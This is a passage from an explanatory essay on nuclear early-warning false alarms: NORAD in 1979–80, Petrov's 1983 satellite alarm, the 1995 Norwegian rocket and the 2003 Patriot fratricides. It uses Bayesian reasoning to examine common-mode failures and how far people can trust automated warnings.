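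The accounts disagree about when the Pacific Command aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater say it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but Budura says it did so about two minutes before NORAD's formal report. Either way, NORAD's command director had rejected the data more than ten minutes before the take-off. The National Security Archive adds that the aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

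The senators and Brown also give different reasons for the Threat Assessment Conference. The senators write that the Pentagon's duty officer convened it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Brown writes in his memo that the Pentagon raised the level of the call and asked for NORAD's assessment. Both could be true if the officer wanted a formal answer before closing the matter, although NORAD had already told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch.

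A story about Brzezinski may date from this night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while Kimball gives 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June, when SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, so he may have merged two incidents.

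The third alarm came on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a program to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not identify this repeat immediately.

NORAD's formal answer came much faster this time. According to Budura's timeline, the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference after two minutes, NORAD reported no confidence in the warning 90 seconds later, and the conference ended at four minutes. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

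GAO lists 6 June as another Threat Assessment Conference. This is probably a mistake, because Brown and the senators do not list it as one, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers contained the alarm before it reached that level.

Accounts also differ on whether the repeat was an accident. Brown told Carter it was a recurrence that the new program had failed to prevent. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD deliberately returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded. If so, NORAD was again running a test on equipment that fed live displays, seven months after a test had caused the November alarm.

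### How zeros became missiles

The faulty chip was in a communications multiplexer, a device that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously so that each post could check that its line worked. Hart and Goldwater explain that a line-check message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, affecting different fields in messages to different posts. A field of zeros could become 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

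One wrong bit is enough to change a 0 to a 2, because in the usual codes for digits the last four bits are 0000 for 0 and 0010 for 2. The chip that investigators blamed, a 74175, stores four bits. A single wrong bit does not easily explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May, because the last four bits for 9 are 1001, which differs from 0000 in two places. The six missiles on 6 June could be the sum of three 2s in separate fields, though Brown's memo does not explain either number.

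The evidence that the 46-cent chip was at fault was strong but incomplete. Several laboratories examined tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as a cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and the National Security Archive notes that Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement.

The multiplexer came after the computers that analysed the attack, so better analysis could not have prevented the error. NORAD's displays received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to other posts. When SAC telephoned NORAD about 200 missiles, both groups of officers accurately described their own displays, but neither could see the other's.

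### The repairs

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This removed the faulty multiplexer from the system, but NORAD also lost some of the displays that helped with detailed attack assessment. The command posts kept a voice circuit open so that officers could quickly identify false displays.

Engineers then replaced the line check with an ordinary communications test that contained no missile counts, so a stray digit could no longer make it look like an attack warning. New programs compared each outgoing message with the information that had gone into it. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every such warning.

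Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender computes a number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. In a much simpler version that adds up the digits, the sender would attach a 0 to a field of 0000. If a chip changed the field to 0200, the receiver would get 2 and reject the message. The sender must compute the number before the message reaches the faulty part, because a number computed afterwards would match the corrupted version.

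SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with the data arriving directly from the sensors. Budura is more specific, writing that SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or until SAC received direct data from the satellites or coastal radars.

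Hart and Goldwater also criticised the government's slow rules for buying computers, which they thought guaranteed obsolete equipment. GAO found no link between those rules and the false warnings. It blamed errors in operating procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

The repairs dealt with known faults, but others remained. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony given five years after the June alarms, reported that "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers still did not process data in the same way as those of other commands.

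### The odds that an alarm is real

The Senate investigation counted how often the warning system had called officers together over 18 months.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

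The routine conferences followed real physical events or changes to the sensors. Equipment faults were a separate source of false warnings. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that faults caused two or three false warnings a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

Four Threat Assessment Conferences in 18 months may not have been unusual. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that the conference on 21 June 1978 was already the third that year. A computer mistake at the North Dakota radar had caused the June conference. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar should be among the last sensors to detect one.

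None of the 147 possible threats, about 98 a year, was an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and always triggers this kind of conference. Over 1,000 years, officers would face about 98,000 false alarms and one real one. With no other evidence, the chance that a given alarm is real would be about 1 in 98,000, or 0.001 per cent.

Now add a radar whose errors are independent of whatever caused the alarm. Assume that it confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and only 0.1 per cent of false alarms. It would confirm 98 of the 98,000 false alarms, and it would have a 0.99 chance of confirming the real attack. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is therefore

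0.99 / (0.99 + 98) ≈ 1 per cent.

This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its evidence has appeared. If A is a real attack, F a false alarm and C the radar's confirmation, then

P(A | C) = P(C | A) × P(A) / [P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | F) × P(F)].

P(A) and P(F) are the probabilities before the radar reports, and P(C | A) is the probability of confirmation if the attack is real. Dividing by the matching formula for a false alarm gives a simpler version:

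odds after confirmation = odds before × P(C | A) / P(C | F).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 0.99/0.001, or 990, so the radar's report multiplies the odds of a real attack by 990. Even so, about 99 in 100 confirmed alarms would be false, because real attacks are so rare. If attacks came once a century instead of once a millennium, the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would be about 9 per cent.

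The calculation treats all alarms alike, but officers could also see the details on their screens. In June 1980 the missile counts changed erratically and differed between command posts, and the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs landing that no sensor had detected. A random fault is much more likely than an attack to produce that combination. The command posts gave these oddities and the lack of sensor detections as their reasons for rejecting the data. In November 1979 the pattern was less helpful, because the software had simulated a plausible attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display showed the signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

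### When the confirmation shares the fault

Wright also points out that the November warning appeared at more than one command centre, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the displays were all repeating the output of the same computer system, so their agreement added almost no evidence of an attack.

This is an example of a common-mode failure, in which one fault corrupts several supposedly independent sources at once. To see how much damage it does, suppose that 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that also fakes the radar's confirmation. Of the 98,000 false alarms, 980 would then receive a false confirmation from the shared cause. The radar's ordinary errors would confirm about 97 of the rest. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to

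0.99 / (0.99 + 980 + 97) ≈ 0.09 per cent.

The shared cause makes confirmation about 11 times less informative, even though 99 per cent of false alarms do not involve it.

Adding sensors does not solve the problem. If the sensors' errors were fully independent, confirmation by a second radar of the same quality would raise the chance of a real attack from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If the shared cause can fake both confirmations, the chance rises only to about 0.1 per cent. In general, if a shared cause fakes every confirmation in a fraction q of false alarms, extra sensors cannot increase the odds of a real attack by more than a factor of 1/q, which is 100 here.

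In 1979 and 1980, the faults did not affect the direct lines from the satellites and coastal radars, so officers at SAC and the Pentagon could quickly challenge NORAD's data. If the 1979 simulation had also reached those lines, the officers would have seen a consistent picture of an attack and had much less reason to doubt it.

Brown told Carter that, with the move to the backup computer, all command centres would receive the same information. This would prevent a repeat of the confusion of 3 June, when each centre had different numbers. But those differences had also been a clue that the warning was false, and a fault in the backup computer could show every centre the same false attack.

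### The same alarm in a crisis

The odds of an attack before any alarm sounds depend on the political situation. Suppose leaders believe there is a 1 per cent chance of attack during a month-long crisis, and false alarms continue at the usual rate of about eight a month. The odds that a given alarm is real are then about 1 in 820, more than 100 times higher than in the peacetime example. The sensors and their error rates are the same in both columns below.

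| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, peacetime | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| Alarm plus independent radar confirmation | 1% | 55% |
| Alarm plus radar confirmation, with the shared cause | 0.09% | 10% |

These figures are invented, but the comparison shows why misjudging whether sources are independent is most dangerous in a crisis. In a crisis, an officer who overlooked the shared cause would think an attack more likely than not, when the chance was 10 per cent. In peacetime, the same mistake would leave the estimate at 1 per cent, low enough for most people to wait.

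Officers may also interpret the same evidence differently. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the false alerts might have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or severe political tension. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officials could have been "jumpier" and launched bombers or worse. The higher chance of attack in a crisis makes a warning more likely to be real. But a crisis could also cause more false alarms if both sides held more exercises and test launches, which would partly offset this effect.

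### Did people correct the machine?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people recognised that the equipment had produced false data and prevented any irreversible response. The senators also defended SAC's decision to start its bombers' engines. The bombers had only minutes to escape an attack, and senior leaders controlled all of the many further steps required before a nuclear mission. Brown had drawn a similar lesson from the November alarm, which he thought showed that human judgement could override computer mistakes.

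Podvig judges the handling of the June alarms less favourably. He argues that officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though they had direct sensor data showing no attack. He sees no reasonable explanation for the Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June, and thinks officers could have ended the incident much earlier. By 6 June they knew the system was generating false messages, but SAC sounded its alarm anyway and kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig attributes these responses to checklists that assumed a Soviet attack could come at any minute and gave officers no way to record that they did not trust the display.

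SAC's first response on 3 June is easy to defend. Starting an engine does little harm and losing the bombers on the ground would be far more serious, so it makes sense to act on weak evidence. But the duty officer was under orders to alert the force on any indication, so his action followed directly from the display and was hardly a case of human judgement correcting a computer.

The later steps fit Podvig's account better. Hart and Goldwater themselves write that officers at every command post were convinced the data were false before the call went to the higher level. Moving the call to that level still triggered a procedure that put Pacific Command's aircraft in the air. The officers were right, but the checklist led to actions that made sense only if the missiles might be real.

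Officers could sometimes depart from procedure. On 3 October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile and reported with high confidence that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general. The officer considered the call but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. He could check a specific prediction against the clock. In June 1980, by contrast, the numbers kept changing, and new ones replaced those that officers had already rejected.

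Odom, who was on the call, found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He was glad the White House switchboard could have connected the president instantly, but he added that the president would have had only uncertain data, on which nobody could have made a confident decision.

The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers decided on 3 June that the data were false, and they asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also questioned whether any checklist could cover every scenario, and whether training gave officers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement.

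Brown worried about the same danger. He told Carter in the Department of Defense memo that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers, and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. SAC's new rule made a needless alert less likely, but in a real attack bomber crews might have to wait for NORAD's judgement before starting their engines.

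## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors correctly detected no attack, and the errors arose in the equipment behind them. On 26 September 1983, the error began with the sensor, when a Soviet satellite picked up sunlight reflected from clouds and the software reported five American missile launches. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars correctly tracked a real rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but Russia's warning system misread it.

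### The view from the Oko satellites

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would appear against black space, whereas American DSP satellites look down on the whole visible face of the Earth. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, the Oko orbit ranged from about 600 to 39,700 kilometres above the Earth and took half a day. Once a day, the high point fell over northern Europe, and from there the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle.

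The satellite was then at a low angle above the horizon as seen from a missile over the United States. Its line of sight continued past the missile and down towards the Earth, which it cleared only if the missile had climbed high enough. The formula for the radar horizon gives the required height if this angle replaces d/R. The missile had to reach 24 kilometres if the satellite was 5 degrees above the horizon, and about 140 kilometres if it was 12 degrees above. Podvig puts the practical limit at about 12 degrees for a Minuteman, the main American ICBM, at burnout. Each satellite stayed below that limit for about six hours a day, so continuous watch required at least four satellites. The designers planned for up to nine.

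Forden and colleagues explain that the grazing view also reduced false alarms from sunlight, because light from clouds near the Earth's edge takes a longer, slanting path through the air, which absorbs it. Analysts usually attribute the design to poor Soviet detectors. Podvig accepts that as one reason but adds that the system only had to detect ICBMs launched from American territory, and that a geostationary satellite looking down on the United States would have been out of sight of Soviet ground stations.

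The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow, where computers judged whether a bright spot was a launch. Smaller telescopes gave the operators a wide-angle view in infrared and visible light as a secondary check. The designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, according to Podvig's post *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022) on his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces.

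### How sunlight passed for rocket exhaust

According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up shortly after midnight Moscow time in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. These clouds lie above much of the air that would otherwise absorb the light, so the satellite's design gave less protection against their reflections. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections properly. The explanations are compatible, since the alignment would have produced the reflections that the software mishandled.

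Forden suggests this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service in 1982. He links it to the autumn equinox, but the satellites had already been through two equinoxes by then, so the season alone cannot explain the alarm. A satellite and a bank of high cloud also had to be in the right places, a combination rare enough that testers could easily have missed it.

The designers knew that sunlight could blind a satellite, so they spaced the orbits to let several satellites watch the missile fields at once. This made it less likely that reflections would affect all of them. Podvig's launch records show seven working satellites in September 1983, enough for overlapping views during most of the day but not all of it. There may therefore have been no second satellite in position to check the first one's readings against.

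Forden thinks the Soviet Union later put warning satellites in geostationary orbit to get a second viewing angle. The first operational one reached its position in May 1984. But the Soviet government had registered that position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, so the plan predated the 1983 alarm.

### What Petrov did with the alarm

The officer in charge at Serpukhov-15 was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Relations with the United States were tense. Soviet forces had shot down a civilian airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. In Sweeney's (2022) retelling, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, the system reported one missile, then another, until it had reported five.

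Most of what the public knows about the next few minutes comes from Petrov. His role became known in 1993 through an interview with Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence units. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from a Russian research group, notes that details changed between Petrov's interviews. He said in some that he had been forbidden to use information from the operators watching the satellite images, but in others that their failure to confirm a launch had helped him decide.

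Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. The PIR Center article also has problems. It dismisses the Western story as propaganda and relies heavily on another retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still on trial and were not part of the decision process. Podvig's history says they formally entered combat service in 1982. The date of the alarm is not entirely certain either. One semi-official Russian account places it in July 1983, though Podvig thinks that may be a mistake.

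Popular accounts often say that Petrov blocked the alert. According to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he waited five minutes and then logged a malfunction instead of notifying his superiors. Forden also writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert on. But Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he telephoned his command after two minutes and said the alarm was false. Podvig explains that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. Petrov therefore could not have kept this one from his superiors, but he could tell them he thought the computer was wrong.

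In many retellings, the computer gave its warning a high reliability rating, but Podvig does not mention one in his accounts. Such a rating would normally measure how well a signal met the software's criteria for a launch, not the chance of an attack. The reflections evidently met those criteria, and with or without a rating, the software sent an alarm to higher command.

### Why he thought it was false

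Petrov's best-known reason was the small number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said, according to Forden. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive.

He also distrusted the new system. Only seven of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, and Podvig records that malfunctions and software problems continued after the system entered service. An officer who knew this history had reason to suspect a fault even before considering what the screen showed.

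The lack of radar confirmation is a weaker reason. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that ground radars had still not corroborated the launches minutes later. But an ICBM launched from the American interior would still have been below the radars' horizon two or even five minutes after the alarm, so they would have detected nothing even in a real attack. The absence of radar detections therefore could not have justified Petrov's telephone call, although it could have confirmed his judgement later.

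According to WGBH, Petrov insisted that he relied more on gut feeling than on logic. The later explanations of his decision may therefore make his thinking that night seem more orderly than it was.

### Whether the alarm could have started a war

In *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, Podvig disputes the claim that Petrov saved the world. He argues that the claim assumes a policy of launch on warning, which the Soviet Union did not have. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles that survived. In the 1980s they were moving towards an option to fire while an attack was still in progress, but in both cases they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing.

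There were also at least three levels of command above Petrov's: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. If none had, the most they would have done was issue a preliminary command, which would have readied the nuclear forces to retaliate.

Forden, however, thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of reported launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. Podvig's more detailed account of Soviet procedure makes that seem unlikely. But it describes what leaders planned to do, and frightened leaders might have acted differently. Podvig acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The alarm was serious enough to cause what a Russian account calls a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

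### A research rocket that looked like a Trident

The rocket of January 1995 was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. Research rockets often flew from there, but this one was larger and had four stages. Through a series of coincidences, it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues reconstruct the match:

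- The first two stages fell away below the radar horizon, so the radars never detected them.
- The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view. It then trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile.
- The fourth stage had about the speed and altitude of a Trident flying on its second stage.
- The rocket ejected its nose cone at a similar height and speed to a Trident.

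They consider it nearly certain that the radar computers had instructions to raise an alarm when they detected this pattern.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) identifies the radar station as Olenegorsk, in Russia's far northwest. The station is a little over 700 kilometres from Andøya, so its radar could detect objects there only above about 40 kilometres. Podvig lists the older radar at Olenegorsk as using wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres and antenna faces 200 metres wide and 20 metres high. A beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the size of the antenna, so at Andøya it would have been about 6 kilometres wide and 60 kilometres tall. Such a radar can follow an object's path but can't make out its shape.

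Although it was a single rocket flying away from Russia, it could still look like the start of a war because it crossed the path that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. Forden and colleagues explain that a Trident on that course could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars before the main attack.

Russia's satellites provided evidence against that interpretation. The Oko constellation was at full strength and would have detected a mass launch of American ICBMs, but it had detected none. It could not detect launches from the oceans. According to Podvig's history, two newer satellites then in orbit could detect submarine launches in the Atlantic, but the military did not accept that part of the system until 1996. Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes, until it was near the top of its flight. That is plausible, because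 a rocket takes just under 11 minutes to coast to 1,453 kilometres, the altitude given by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe.

### The notice that did not arrive

Norway had told Russia about the 1995 rocket flight weeks in advance, according to Scientific American (1997), but the message did not reach the right people. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts. One, from a historical dictionary, says Norway notified more than 30 countries. Another, from a Russian newspaper, says the notice gave the launch site but no time, because the launch depended on the weather.

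Even if the notice had reached the radar crew, they would therefore have had some doubt. They would have known to expect a large rocket from Andøya, but not that it would launch that morning. A better notice would have specified the rocket's stages and planned path, which the crew could have compared with the radar track.

The United States and Russia later agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing warning data. Forden saw little value in it, partly because US officials admitted that in 1995 it would only have helped by passing on the launch notice. But that help would have mattered, because the radar crew did not have the notice.

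### How far the alert went

The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase linked him to his defence minister and generals but, contrary to the popular image, had no firing button. He said they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end".

Later accounts disagree about almost everything that happened above the radar station in the chain of command. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers automatically activated the system up to Yeltsin's briefcase. He added that officers lowered the alert within minutes and that it reportedly never reached the missile crews. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* reported a heightened alert throughout the strategic forces. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army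 but was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the following day.

Yeltsin and parts of the military had reasons to make the alert look important. Yeltsin's army was struggling in Chechnya, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The branches of the military that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces. Other Russian officials had reason to play the alert down, since a serious false alarm would suggest incompetence. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a defence ministry research institute, said there had been no danger at all.

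Western accounts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about Russian policy. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, assuming that Yeltsin had to decide immediately whether to fire. Podvig rates the danger at three out of 10, because he thinks Russia would have waited for nuclear explosions and would not have launched anything in response to one missile. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, went further than Pry and wrote that "we believe" the generals told Yeltsin he had to launch. None of the other accounts that Russia Matters collected supports that claim. Podvig's estimate fits the known procedures better, but it is still a judgement about secret events.

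### What a flight path cannot reveal

A better radar might have ended the 1995 alarm by distinguishing a Black Brant from a Trident. But it could not have shown whether a real Trident was on a test flight or part of an attack, because the missile can follow the same path in both cases. When two explanations predict the same sensor readings, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however precise the readings are.

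Officers at the warning station later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the Norwegian rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and so required no unusual response. A path like that would rule out an attack on a city or missile base, which needs an impact point on Russian soil, but not a radar-blinding attack, whose target is a point in space that the rocket might well cross.

The evidence that could settle the question came from outside the radar: Norway's notice, the lack of other launches and the state of relations with the United States. Software could check a track against announced launches, as NORAD's crews do with their schedule, if someone had entered the notice. The check would need strict limits on time and trajectory, because a program that accepted any rocket from the Andøya area for several weeks would also clear a missile fired from a submarine nearby.

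The 1983 alarm had a different remedy. Sunlight and rocket exhaust differ physically, so a second viewing angle or better software could distinguish them. The software failed because its designers had not properly allowed for the conditions that arose, a problem that machine-learning engineers call distribution shift when it affects a trained model.

### Testing the five-missile rule

The software at Serpukhov-15 failed, but Petrov's main argument would have been easy to program, so his success doesn't prove, as people often claim, that a machine would have failed in his place. The table applies a simple version of his argument to the cases so far, using an invented threshold of 50 missiles. It treats any report below the threshold as false and any larger report as an attack.

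| Event | Missiles reported | Answer under the rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | More than 200 from submarines | Attack | No |
| SAC's display, 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 within seconds | False, then attack | Yes, then no |
| Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | 5 | False | Yes |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | 1 | False | Yes |
| Hypothetical attack to blind radars | 1 | False | No |

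The rule gives the right answer in 1983 and 1995, but under it the simulated attack of 1979, the most realistic false alarm, would have counted as real. A small first salvo would also count as a false alarm, including the single radar-blinding missile that Russian officers feared in 1995. A person applying Petrov's reasoning faces the same limits.

A better program would treat the number of missiles as evidence, without letting it alone decide whether an attack is real. Suppose that 5 per cent of real attacks would begin with a handful of missiles and that half of all false alarms show a handful. A report of five missiles should then cut the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. That would usually be enough to justify waiting for radar, but not enough to justify ignoring the report. The 5 per cent has to come from an assumption about the enemy's plans, because nobody has a record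 of nuclear attacks from which to calculate it.

Petrov's distrust is harder to automate because he could doubt the whole system without knowing what was wrong with it. Designers can program in a general rate of false alarms, but they would presumably have fixed this particular fault if they had known about it.

One officer's success on one night does not show how often others would reach the same judgment. In a Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces blog post about AI and the 1980 alarms, Podvig argues that a human operator is little help unless he can reach the conclusion Petrov did. That depends partly on training. Petrov expected a massive strike because his superiors had told him to expect one. If they had warned him about a small surprise attack on Soviet leaders or radars, five missiles might have looked like the attack he expected.

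## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on trust in automated advice

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles. It plays no part in strategic warning, but its crews must also decide whether to believe a computer's report of an incoming missile, and they may have only a minute to do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units mistook a British Tornado (23 March) and a US Navy F/A-18 (2 April) for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The US Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the computer rather than distrust it as Petrov had in 1983.

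### A firing mode from nuclear missile defence

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system whose designers expected it to intercept missiles at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to identify.

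Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. One of the Army's investigators later told him that everything that happened to Patriot in 2003 had been predicted in the paper.

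Patriot's automation worked against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

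Two shootdowns in 2 million observations would be a failure rate of one per million. But American units had only 11 engagements by Hawley's count, so two of the 11, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. As with attack alarms, real missiles were so rare that a tiny error rate still produced a large share of mistaken shots.

### The loss of the Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

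The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have missed an unfamiliar missile, however. Several other checks could have exposed the mistake.

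| Possible check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit |
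| Watching the track for longer | The crew fired before the flight path changed |
| Safe routes for returning aircraft | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because the software already used it as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile. Anyone who treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as separate signs of danger would have counted the same evidence twice. The board concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it might not have answered in either mode.

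Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board judged that the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the crew had only about a minute to decide and believed they were the target. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The British explanation is more convincing because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4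 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The designers of the rules should therefore have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fit that definition only loosely, because they had little other evidence. They could have doubted the symbol on general grounds, as Petrov did, but nothing on their screens clearly contradicted it.

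### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, some units put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but they left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

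CENTCOM gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

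Hawley argues that the original track was a false missile track created by radar interference, not the aircraft. In his account, the interceptor, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. He had earlier written, in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), that the system misclassified the jet itself. The interference explanation makes more physical sense, since a jet is far slower than a ballistic missile and flies a different kind of path. CENTCOM's summary did not explain how operators could have mistaken a jet for a ballistic missile.

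In both versions, the batteries' agreement was weak confirmation because they used the same kind of radar and classification software and could easily make the same error. If interference caused the track, a single source may have affected both radars. The command centre's agreement added little unless it had different data, and no public account mentions any. This was a common-mode failure on a much smaller scale than NORAD's in 1979.

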